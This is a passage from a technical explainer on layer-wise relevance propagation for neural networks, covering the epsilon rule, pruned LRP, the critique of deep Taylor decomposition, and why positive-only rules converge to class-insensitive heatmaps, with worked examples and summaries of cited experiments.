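| Gini index | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The scores of A's inputs hardly change, while those of B's inputs shrink to a sixth of their LRP-0 values. This raises the Gini index from 0.08 to 0.39. The increase comes entirely from the difference in shrinkage between the two neurons, since the proportions among each neuron's input scores stay the same.

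The epsilon rule's smaller score is an improvement for B's first input. Setting this input to zero switches B off but lowers the output by only 0.1, so LRP-0's score of 5.1 is far too high. The smaller score is a serious error for B's second input, which is a strong inhibitor. Setting it to zero raises B's activation from 0.1 to 5.1 and the output from 10.1 to 15.1. Only A's first input has a larger effect, yet the epsilon rule gives B's second input the smallest score of all four.

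Whether the epsilon rule beats LRP-0 here depends on the test. The average squared gap between the scores and the leave-one-out effects is 4.5 for the epsilon rule and 6.25 for LRP-0. The epsilon rule also ranks the inputs in the same order as the effects, from most positive to most negative, whereas LRP-0 ranks B's first input above A's second. But a reader who looks only at the two or three largest scores, as sparse attributions encourage, will miss the inhibitor. LRP-0 also predicts the effects of small changes better, as in the earlier examples.

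$z$ can be small either because the contributions are weak or because they offset each other, as B's do. A neuron with contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 would also have a net input of 0.1 and pass on 17%. Filtering out that neuron would do little harm, because neither input has much effect. The epsilon rule treats both cases the same way because the fraction it passes on depends only on the net input.

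### Small and large values of epsilon

People use the epsilon rule either to avoid dividing by a number close to zero or to filter, and the two purposes need very different values of $\varepsilon$. A value such as 0.000001 is enough to avoid the division problem, and B would then pass on 99.999% of its relevance. Filtering needs a value comparable to the net inputs of the neurons one wants to suppress. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1 at every layer and describes this as relatively large. If a report mentions "the epsilon rule" without giving $\varepsilon$, readers can't tell whether any filtering took place.

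Knowing the value of $\varepsilon$ isn't enough without also knowing the scale of the activations, because a fixed $\varepsilon$ can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose we multiply B's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100. The network's function doesn't change, but B's net input is now 10, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it passes on 95% of its relevance instead of 17%, and the inhibitor's score goes from −0.83 to −4.76.

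### The conflict with conservation

The relevance that the epsilon rule absorbs is lost, so the scores in the example add up to 9.54 instead of 10.1. The loss grows with depth. If every neuron passed on 95% of its relevance, about 60% of the output would be left after ten layers. Samek and colleagues accept this loss in their chapter, saying that some rules lose relevance by design to improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

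Rescaling all four scores by the same factor would restore the total to 10.1 and leave the Gini index at 0.39, but the inhibitor's score would be only −0.88. Conserving relevance at each neuron would require multiplying B's scores by six and A's by 1.05, which would give exactly the LRP-0 scores, with their Gini index of 0.08. The epsilon rule thus makes attributions sparser only by breaking conservation at individual neurons.

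### Pruned LRP

Other methods can make an attribution sparser and still conserve the total. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove weak neurons from the backward pass altogether. At each layer, their method works as follows:

1. Pass relevance down to the layer with an ordinary rule.
2. Sort the neurons by relevance, and remove the weakest ones as long as they hold no more than a chosen proportion $p$ of the total. Positive and negative relevance are handled separately.
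3. Give the removed relevance to the remaining neurons, then continue to the next layer down.

The method leaves the model intact, so it can remove different neurons for different inputs. It doesn't prune the input layer, because that would only erase weak scores from the finished heatmap. Instead of fixing $p$, one can stop pruning when removing more relevance no longer adds enough sparsity.

The last step has two versions. The simpler one multiplies all remaining scores by the same factor. The other sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and reapplies the propagation rule, so each neuron above divides its relevance among the remaining neurons. This second version can reverse signs. If a neuron has contributions of 3, 3 and −5 and relevance 1, removing one of the 3s changes the sum from 1 to −2. The remaining scores are then −1.5 and 2.5, so the inhibitor appears to support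 the output.

In the example with neurons A and B, B holds only 1% of the relevance, so pruning with $p = 0.05$ removes it. A then receives the full 10.1 and passes 6.06 and 4.04 to its inputs, while both of B's inputs get zero. The total is exactly right, but the inhibitor no longer appears in the attribution. The attribution's Gini index rises to 0.55, so it is now much sparser than the leave-one-out effects, whose index is 0.31. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues handle negative relevance separately to keep strong negative contributions, but that doesn't help here because B's own relevance is weakly positive, and the method removes B before its inputs get any scores.

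The method was tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using photographs from ImageNet and from a dataset with precise outlines of the main object. The baseline was LRP with a composite of rules.

- **Sparsity.** Both versions raised the Gini index sharply, even when $p$ was below 0.2. Rescaling raised it more than reapplying the rule.
- **Faithfulness.** On removal curves, pruned LRP did slightly worse than the baseline, except when they reapplied the rule with $p$ below 0.3.

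The loss of faithfulness came mostly from less important features. With $p = 0.15$, the class score initially fell about as steeply as with the baseline, and the difference appeared later. This could be because pruning erases differences between weak features. Hidden inhibitors could also explain it, because an inhibitor with a score of zero is removed earlier than one with a negative score, and removing it raises the class score.

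The share of relevance inside the object's outline also rose at first, then fell at higher values of $p$ as pruning began to remove the object itself. Like the pointing game, this share measures only location.

The genome experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 250 letters containing known patterns, and networks with either 4 or 32 filters. Pruning again made the attributions sparser and generally moved relevance onto the patterns. In one example it kept parts of a pattern that had lower scores than the noise elsewhere, which cutting off low scores could not have done. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness on this data because they considered small changes to a sequence of letters poorly defined. Replacing single letters and recording how the output changes would still show whether the erased scores mattered.

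### Sparsity and faithfulness measured together

Recent work on attribution often reports sparsity and faithfulness separately. *H-Sets* (2026) uses them as its two main measures, and *FRInGe* (2026) reports the Gini index only to describe the attribution, not to evaluate its faithfulness.

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) measured both sparsity and faithfulness for LRP on VGG-16, using an automatic search to tune the parameters of the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. To measure faithfulness, the paper masked sets of pixels and compared the model's response with the relevance of those pixels.

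| Method | Sparseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.492 | 0.086 |
| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.723 | 0.058 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 0.670 | 1.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.245 | 0.355 |

The epsilon rule gave the sparsest attributions but was about a third less faithful than LRP-0. Grad-CAM was the least sparse and more faithful than either. The alpha-beta rule improved on LRP-0 in both sparsity and faithfulness, so the two don't always conflict. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the alpha-beta rule for both at once, a single setting reached 0.672 and 1.44.

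Zhang and colleagues define their faithfulness score as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but they report 1.46 for the alpha-beta rule. Their printed formula for sparseness can't give values below 1 and rises as relevance spreads out, so the reported values must come from a different formula, probably the Gini index. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the table is weak evidence about the size of any trade-off.

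Different rules did better in a study with known ground truth. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tested LRP on networks that process nodes and the connections between them, using data in which certain nodes carried the signal. When these nodes formed a structure such as a pathway, the epsilon and gamma rules put about 93–98% of the relevance on them, compared with 55–67% for the alpha-beta and positive-only rules. The networks were equally accurate throughout the comparison. The higher shares are evidence of faithfulness if the networks relied on those nodes.

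Here the more concentrated attributions were also more accurate. But when the signal was very sparse, all the rules did badly. They put only about 17–23% of the relevance on the correct nodes, and the highest-scoring node was correct in only 27–33% of cases.

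## Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification for the rules

Noise reduction and sparsity are reasons to prefer certain attributions, but they don't show that a particular formula for dividing relevance is correct. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) considered the usual choice of rules mainly heuristic. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, they tried to justify several rules mathematically by deriving them from Taylor expansions, a standard way of approximating functions. The 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* cites this derivation as a theoretical justification for the method. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the theory is loose enough to justify any attribution.

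### Taylor expansions and root points

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function $f$ using its value and its slopes at a chosen point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \text{remainder}$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the difference between $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ by the slope of $f$ along input $i$, so it can serve as the score of that input. If $f(\tilde x) = 0$, then $\tilde x$ is a root point, and the scores add up to $f(x)$ apart from the remainder.

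Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects buildings. A good root point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky left alone, because this removes what the network detects and changes as little else as possible.

Searching for such a root for a whole network is slow and may fail. Even a successful search may produce an adversarial example, which is so close to the original input that the difference explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, in terms of the activations in the layer below. This is much easier because a ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active. Its roots lie where its sum reaches zero, and the expansion from there to the actual input has no remainder.

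### Deriving the rules

The expansion requires a formula for how a neuron's relevance depends on the activations below it. The theory assumes that relevance is approximately the neuron's activation times a constant:

$$R_k \approx a_k c_k$$

This is exact at the output, where $c_k = 1$. While the neuron is active, the slope of $a_k c_k$ with respect to $a_j$ is $w_{jk} c_k$. Expanding around a point $\tilde a$ therefore gives neuron $j$ the share

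$$(a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k.$$

Each choice of $\tilde a$ now gives a propagation rule. For the epsilon rule, the chapter by Samek and colleagues shrinks all the activations by the same factor, so that $\tilde a_j = \delta a_j$ with $\delta = \varepsilon/(a_k + \varepsilon)$. Since $1 - \delta = a_k/(a_k + \varepsilon)$, the share becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,a_j w_{jk} c_k = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k + \varepsilon}\,a_k c_k = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k + \varepsilon}\,R_k.$$

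For the example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(10, 9)$, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $\delta = 0.5$ and the point $(5, 4.5)$. The scores are $10 - 5 = 5$ and $-(9 - 4.5) = -4.5$, as before. The neuron's output at $(5, 4.5)$ is 0.5, so this point is not quite a root, and that 0.5 is the relevance the epsilon rule absorbs. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the point moves to the origin and the rule becomes LRP-0.

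The other rules come from moving along a line from the actual activations until the neuron's sum reaches zero. If the line is $\tilde a = a - t v$, solving for $t$ gives neuron $j$ the share

$$\frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}\,R_k.$$

The direction $v$ determines the rule. The gamma rule uses $v_j = a_j(1 + \gamma)$ for inputs with positive weights and $v_j = a_j$ for the rest. Multiplying $v_j$ by the weight $w_{jk}$ gives $a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$, the numerator of the gamma rule.

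The pixel rule, $z^B$, uses the range $[l_j, h_j]$ of each input. Its line runs toward the corner of these ranges where the neuron's pre-activation is lowest, with inputs at $l_j$ if their weights are positive and at $h_j$ if their weights are negative. The direction for input $j$ is therefore $x_j - l_j$ for a positive weight and $x_j - h_j$ for a negative one, and multiplying by the weight gives $x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-$.

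The table shows these roots for the example neuron, assuming that both inputs range from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Direction, positive weight | Direction, negative weight | Root | Distance from (10, 9) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $a_j$ | $a_j$ | (0, 0) | 13.45 | 10, −9 |
| Gamma 0.25 | $1.25\,a_j$ | $a_j$ | (6.43, 6.43) | 4.40 | 3.57, −2.57 |
| Positive-only | $a_j$ | 0 | (9, 9) | 1 | 1, 0 |
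| $z^B$ | $a_j - l_j$ | $a_j - h_j$ | (9.09, 9.09) | 0.91 | 0.91, 0.09 |
| $w^2$ | $w_{jk}$ | $w_{jk}$ | (9.5, 9.5) | 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative, so that each neuron is off when its inputs are all zero and the search lines always reach a root. When they explained image networks with positive biases, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives relevance.

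Negative biases cause a different problem for LRP-0. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 4)$ is inactive at the origin, so its slope there is zero and, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, the origin is not a valid root. A line from $x_2 = 9$ toward zero reaches a root at $x_2 = 4$. Expanding at that root assigns all of the neuron's relevance to $x_2$, as LRP-0 does when its denominator omits the bias.

### The premises behind the derivation

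The case for the rules depends on three premises:

1. A neuron's relevance is locally proportional to its activation.
2. A root point near the data gives a better explanation than a distant one.
3. The chosen root is admissible, meaning that the layer could receive it as input and the expansion is valid there.

**Proportional relevance.** Below the top layer, the supposed constant is a formula that depends on the activations. For the positive-only rule it is

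$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+\, a_k c_k}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}.$$

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, argue that $c_j$ depends very weakly on $a_j$ because the two nested sums dilute the influence of $a_j$. If so, the approximation carries over from each layer to the next.

The dilution can fail in a small network. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example neuron are activations of hidden neurons. The positive-only rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1, so the constant is 1/10. If $x_1$ falls to 9.5, the approximation predicts a relevance of 0.95, but the rule gives 0.5. The relevance reaches zero at $x_1 = 9$, while the approximation has its root at $x_1 = 0$. Wider layers should reduce this error when only one activation changes, but moving to a root can change many at once.

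In their chapter, Samek and colleagues attribute LRP-0's noise to its root at the origin, which is far from the data and likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They say the epsilon rule's point is closer to the data and so puts the explanation in a better context.

The earlier example of two microphones, one picking up a voice over traffic and the other only the traffic, shows what context means here. LRP-0 compares the recording with silence, $(0, 0)$. The positive-only rule compares it with $(9, 9)$, the same traffic without the voice, so only the voice gets a score. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ compares it with the same recording at half the volume. This is closer to the original recording than silence is, but the voice and the traffic are both halved, so the two microphones' scores have the same ratio as under LRP-0.

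A nearer root isn't always better for predicting the effects of changes. The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root and gives each input a score of 0.5. Its infidelity is 45.3 for full removals and 0.23 for 5% reductions, compared with 40.5 and 0 for LRP-0. Its scores correctly account for the difference between $(10, 9)$ and $(9.5, 9.5)$, but most users probably don't have that comparison in mind. In a network, each neuron also has its own root, so a heatmap combines many comparisons and doesn't correspond to a single alternative image.

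In the hidden layers of a ReLU network, a neuron's inputs can't be negative, so a root with negative values is inadmissible. Montavon and colleagues therefore search along a segment that stays within the allowed range and must contain a root. This is convenient to compute, but it doesn't always find the nearest admissible root. The example neuron's nearest root, $(9.5, 9.5)$, has no negative values, so choosing the nearest admissible root would lead to the $w^2$ rule rather than the positive-only rule recommended in the theory for hidden layers.

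These requirements also allow a root that gives the opposite explanation. The point $(10, 10)$ is within the range and exactly as far from $(10, 9)$ as the positive-only rule's root is. It gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, so the input that lowers the output gets the entire score. One can find this root just as simply, by raising the inputs with negative weights instead of lowering those with positive weights.

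Montavon and colleagues did little to test the premises in their experiments. They trained networks to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and 0 if it contained only the distractor. The heatmaps put most of the relevance on the correct digit, which is some evidence in the method's favour. But the quantitative tests only checked whether the scores were all positive and added up to the output. The propagation formulas already guarantee both properties, and Montavon and colleagues note that giving all the relevance to the first pixel would satisfy them too.

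The requirement of positive scores is questionable because it assumes that there is no evidence against the model's output, which is false for the example neuron. Later uses of the theory dropped this requirement, since the epsilon and gamma rules can give negative scores.

In the same paper's supplement, LRP with rules tuned by hand sometimes produced sharper heatmaps than the derived rules and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. But the best settings varied between networks, and some produced artefacts. Montavon and colleagues left explaining the sharper heatmaps to future work.

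### Fixed roots lead back to the gradient

Sixt and Landgraf drop the simplifying assumption that $c_k$ is constant and apply the Taylor expansion to the exact relevance function at every layer. They distinguish two cases, depending on whether the root moves when the activations change slightly.

With one neuron per layer, the relevance of an activation $a$ is

$$R(a) = g\,\big(a - \tilde a(a)\big)$$

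where $g$ is the slope of the relevance in the layer above, as a function of $a$. To continue to the layer below, one needs the slope of $R$, which the product rule gives as

$$\frac{dR}{da} = g\left(1 - \frac{d\tilde a}{da}\right) + \frac{dg}{da}\,(a - \tilde a).$$

The last term is zero within a linear region, a set of inputs over which the network behaves as a single linear function. If the root is locally constant, $d\tilde a/da$ is zero as well, so the slope of $R$ is simply $g$. Each layer then multiplies the slope by its own weights, exactly as the chain rule does, and the input scores are

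$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

If the root is at zero, the decomposition is gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots a sensible choice, because one would only have to search for a root once in each linear region. But this choice defeats the purpose of the theory, which was to find an explanation more stable than the gradient.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would allow roots outside the linear region, but the term with $dg/da$ would then no longer vanish, and each additional layer would add a higher derivative. Sixt and Landgraf consider it unclear how these derivatives would behave. A later section covers Taylor-based rules for the softmax and for products in transformers.

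### Moving roots can justify anything

If the root depends on the activations, the term $d\tilde a/da$ affects the relevance of every layer below. The theory restricts where the root is, but not how it changes with the activations, so one can choose this term to produce almost any result.

The example neuron is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose that it receives $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)$ and $x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2)$, with $u_1 = 10$ and $u_2 = 9$. Take two formulas for its root:

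- **Fixed root.** The root is always $(9, 9)$. The relevance of $x_1$ is then $x_1 - 9$, which depends only on $x_1$, so all of it goes to $u_1$.
- **Moving root.** Both coordinates of the root equal $x_1 - x_2 + 8$. This is also 9 at the current input, but the relevance of $x_1$ is now $x_1 - (x_1 - x_2 + 8) = x_2 - 8$. It depends only on $x_2$, so all of it goes to $u_2$.

Both formulas give $x_1$ a relevance of 1 and $x_2$ a relevance of 0, and both conserve the total. Yet they assign the output to opposite inputs. With the moving root, the relevance of $x_1$ goes to an input that is not connected to $x_1$.

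The standard rules have moving roots too, so it is not enough to defend the theory by pointing out that nobody uses a root like this. For the example neuron, the positive-only rule's root is $(x_2, x_2)$, so the exact relevance of $x_1$ is $x_1 - x_2$. A full expansion would pass some of that relevance to the neurons that feed $x_2$, but the actual rule doesn't, because it treats the relevance of $x_1$ as $0.1\,x_1$. The standard rules therefore depend on this approximation as well as on the roots, and the theory gives no independent reason to accept the approximation where it is inaccurate.

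As Sixt and Landgraf point out, deep Taylor decomposition also has no proof of uniqueness like the one for Shapley values.

### Testing where the roots lie

Sixt and Landgraf also prove that splitting the network into layers does not make more distant roots valid. A layer's relevance function includes all the layers above it, so its slope can change wherever theirs does. In Sixt and Landgraf's formulation, the roots for a layer must stay within the linear region of the part of the network that starts at that layer.

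They tested this on a network with three ReLU layers, 10 inputs and 10 neurons per layer. The weights were random and the biases were zero or negative. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and calculated the roots for LRP-0, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the $w^2$ rule and the positive-only rule. They then compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the gradients differ, the root must be in a different linear region from the input.

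For all four rules, some roots failed this test. In one case, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires 100%. The network's output at 13.85% of roots was exactly the same as at the original input, so those roots left no difference in output to explain.

These figures probably overstate the problem, partly because the test can reject a root even if the expansion for that neuron is exact. Suppose we add a second neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 5)$, to the example neuron and sum their outputs. The second neuron's root under the positive-only rule is $(5, 9)$. The example neuron switches off on the way to that root, which changes the network's gradient, but the second neuron's own relevance is linear the whole way. This argument is weaker for deeper networks, because neurons that switch off can also change the factor $c_k$.

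Second, the published pseudocode moves each root by an amount proportional to the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation uses the neuron's sum. The two amounts differ whenever $c_k$ isn't 1. For example, a neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(10, 9)$ with a relevance of 3 should have its positive-only root at $(9, 9)$, but the pseudocode puts it at $(7, 9)$, where the neuron is off. The attributions match those of a standard software package to within $10^{-8}$, which confirms the scores but not the positions of the roots.

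The rules choose each neuron's root without checking what happens to the other neurons, so nothing keeps the root in a region where the expansion is valid. This objection holds whatever the exact percentages are. Sixt and Landgraf used an untrained network because a single counterexample disproves a general guarantee. Their counterexample doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks, though they expect it to be worse in deeper ones, which have many more linear regions.

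They also tested the positive-only rule on a network that answers questions about CLEVR's computer-generated scenes with 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The heatmaps for the two answers looked the same, although asking a different question did change the heatmap. So even the rule that the theory recommends for hidden layers can fail to show what distinguishes one answer from another, for reasons the next section explains.

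### Reasons that don't depend on the theory

If deep Taylor decomposition can justify any attribution, deriving a rule from it is no evidence that the rule is faithful. Some of the reasons for the rules don't depend on deep Taylor decomposition. For example, conservation follows from the shares adding up to 1, and the link between LRP-0 and the gradient follows from the chain rule alone.

The claim about noise also survives for a single neuron. If a root is close to the input, the scores can't be very large, because

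$$\sum_j |R_{j \leftarrow k}| \le |c_k|\,\lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert.$$

For the example neuron, the limit is 1.41 times the distance to the root. The limit is 19.02 for LRP-0, whose absolute scores add up to 19, and 1.41 for the positive-only rule, whose scores add up to 1. A nearby root therefore prevents large scores that nearly cancel. The limit applies to any root on the edge of the neuron's active region, including $(10, 10)$, so it is a reason to expect less noise but not to trust the signs or ranking of the scores.

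Input ranges are still a good reason to use $z^B$ at the first layer, because it avoids comparisons with pixel values that no image can contain, which are hard to interpret. But the range doesn't determine a unique rule, since $(9, 9)$, $(9.5, 9.5)$ and $(10, 10)$ are all possible inputs.

Other reasons for choosing a rule concern the reader more than the model. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2019 overview's advice to ask users "what kind of explanation is most understandable". This can help make a heatmap readable, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

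One could still test the theory's central approximation on trained networks by changing the activations below a neuron to those of its root point, rerunning the forward and backward passes, and checking whether the neuron's relevance falls to zero. Repeating this at points between the original activations and the root point would show for which rules and layers, if any, the relevance falls linearly, as the derivation assumes.

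## Why positive-only rules become insensitive to later layers

Applying the positive-only rule at every layer can produce almost identical heatmaps for two different classes, as it did for the right and wrong answers about the CLEVR scenes. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced this to a property of matrix multiplication. Each layer passes relevance down by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices gives nearly the same pattern at the input whichever output the relevance started from.

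### Relevance as a chain of matrices

Let $Z_l$ be the matrix of shares for layer $l$, so that its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the share of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$. The relevance of the inputs is then

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where $v$ holds the score of the class being explained and zeros for all other classes. Choosing a different class changes only $v$.

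If a rule conserves relevance at each neuron, every column of $Z_l$ adds up to 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that the columns add up to 1 for most LRP rules, including the gamma rule, but not for the epsilon rule. The positive-only rule also has no negative shares, so each column can be read as a list of probabilities. The backward pass is then a Markov chain, which moves at random between states with given probabilities. After enough steps, its state usually depends very little on where it started.

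Take two neurons per layer and the same matrix at every layer:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table starts with all the relevance on one of the two outputs.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 | 1/9 |
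| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 | 1/27 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 | 1/243 |

The difference shrinks by a factor of three at each layer, and after five layers the two heatmaps would look the same. The scores add up to 1 at every layer, so checking conservation wouldn't reveal a problem.

### When the shared pattern is wrong

Similar heatmaps for two outputs can be correct. Suppose each layer computes $2a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + 2a_2$. When both inputs are 1, the positive-only rule gives the matrix above. After five layers the outputs are $122x_1 + 121x_2$ and $121x_1 + 122x_2$, so each output depends almost equally on both inputs. LRP-0 gives the same scores because this network has no negative contributions.

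A small change makes the pattern wrong. Let a first layer copy $x_1$ and $x_2$ into $a_1$ and $a_2$, and also compute their sum, $t = x_1 + x_2$. Each of the next five layers keeps $t$ and subtracts it from the other two neurons:

$$a_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 + a_2 - t), \qquad a_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + 2a_2 - t)$$

Since $t = a_1 + a_2$, the first formula returns $a_1$ and the second returns $a_2$. For non-negative inputs, output 1 therefore equals $x_1$ and output 2 equals $x_2$. But the positive-only rule leaves out the subtraction. At $(1, 1)$ it still divides relevance 2/3 to 1/3 at each of the five layers, so it attributes each output almost equally to the two inputs.

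The table shows the two scores that other rules give for output 1 at this input. For output 2, the scores are swapped. The alpha-beta rows include the repair by Gibaru and Nyiri for neurons without negative contributions.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Alpha 5, beta 4 | 6.93 | −5.93 |
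| Positive-only | 0.502 | 0.498 |

At each of the five layers, LRP-0 preserves the difference between the two scores, the gamma rule multiplies it by about 0.71, and the alpha-beta rule multiplies it by $\alpha/3$. The difference shrinks more slowly with $\alpha = 2$ than under the positive-only rule, but with $\alpha = 5$ it grows, leaving the scores for the two outputs much further apart than they should be.

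In this example, the positive-only rule still ranks the correct input first, by a tiny margin, but only because the shared pattern gives both inputs equal relevance. If the input is $(2, 1)$, the shares change with the activations, and the shared pattern puts about 71% of the relevance on $x_1$. The positive-only rule then gives $x_1$ a score of 0.71 and $x_2$ a score of 0.29 for output 2, even though that output is a copy of $x_2$. Removal curves would detect this error because the order is now wrong too.

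The subtraction distinguishes the two outputs in this network. Dropping a negative contribution at a single neuron hides one inhibitor, but dropping negative contributions at every layer also removes the information about which output the relevance came from.

### What the theorem says

Sixt and colleagues proved the following for an infinite sequence of matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ without negative entries. If the sequence approaches a limit, then under the conditions below the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

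$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top$$

Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$. The factor in brackets is a single number, so $v$ affects only the scale and sign of the result. For the positive-only rule, conservation makes that number the total relevance, so the heatmap is the output score multiplied by a fixed pattern $c$. Users usually normalise heatmaps before looking at them, which also removes the scale.

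The theorem has these conditions:

- The matrices must have compatible sizes, and the sizes must stay below some bound.
- No column of the limit may be zero, which would mean that a neuron passes on no relevance.
- No two columns of the limit may be orthogonal. Without negative entries, two columns are orthogonal only if the two neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons.

Neuron $t$ in the example violates the last condition because it passes its relevance only to the copy of itself one layer down. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to all three neurons together, but it does apply to the part of the matrix for $a_1$ and $a_2$.

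The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones. Because the mixing proportions are positive, the new columns lie between the old ones, so the largest angle can't grow. The rest of the proof shows that this angle shrinks to zero outside the excluded cases.

The theorem doesn't give a rate for this, and the rate matters because real networks have a finite number of layers. A standard result about Markov chains provides a bound. The overlap of two neurons in the upper layer is the total relevance they would send to the same places if each had one unit to pass on. If every pair of neurons overlaps by at least $m$, the layer shrinks the difference between any two relevance patterns with the same total to at most $1 - m$ times its previous size. In the matrix above, the overlap is $1/3 +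 1/3 = 2/3$, which gives the threefold reduction.

Overlap also explains why the type of layer matters. Two neurons in a fully connected layer usually share many positive contributions, but two neurons far apart in a convolutional layer share none, so that layer alone needn't bring their patterns closer. Sixt and colleagues note that 1×1 convolutions, whose filters cover a single location, allow convergence only within each location. Larger filters overlap with their neighbours and allow slower convergence across the image. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 locations, so a few 3×3 filters are enough to connect most of them.

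To estimate how fast this convergence is in practice, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the matrices had no negative entries, their product converged exponentially to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every convolution as 1×1, so it shows how quickly channels mix at one location, but not how quickly distant locations mix.

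The theorem covers the positive-only rule as well as the $w^2$ and $z^B$ rules, which were designed to give positive scores. It doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$, whose matrices have negative entries. For PatternAttribution, which estimates a signal from data, Sixt and colleagues could give only partial arguments, supported by measurements on one set of trained patterns. Whether these last two methods also become insensitive to later layers is an empirical question.

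### Experiments on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on a six-layer network trained on small colour photographs, and on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images.

The first test compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a randomly chosen one, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example on VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were visually indistinguishable.

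In the second test, Sixt and colleagues randomised the network's weights from the last layer down to the first. The same methods still produced similar heatmaps after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of every score, as the theorem predicts when the output changes from positive to negative, so they also compared each heatmap with an inverted copy and reported the higher similarity.

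The third test measured convergence directly and left the weights alone. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, passed both down with the same rule, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results at each lower layer:

$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1^\top r_2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert\, \lVert r_2 \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two results differ only in scale. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths through each network.

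| Rule or method | Result of the cosine test |
|---|---|
| Positive-only | Among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | Converged to at least 0.99 |
| Alpha 5, beta 4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable convergence on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Converged more slowly, but still exponentially |
| LRP-0 | Did not converge |
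| DeepLIFT | Did not converge |

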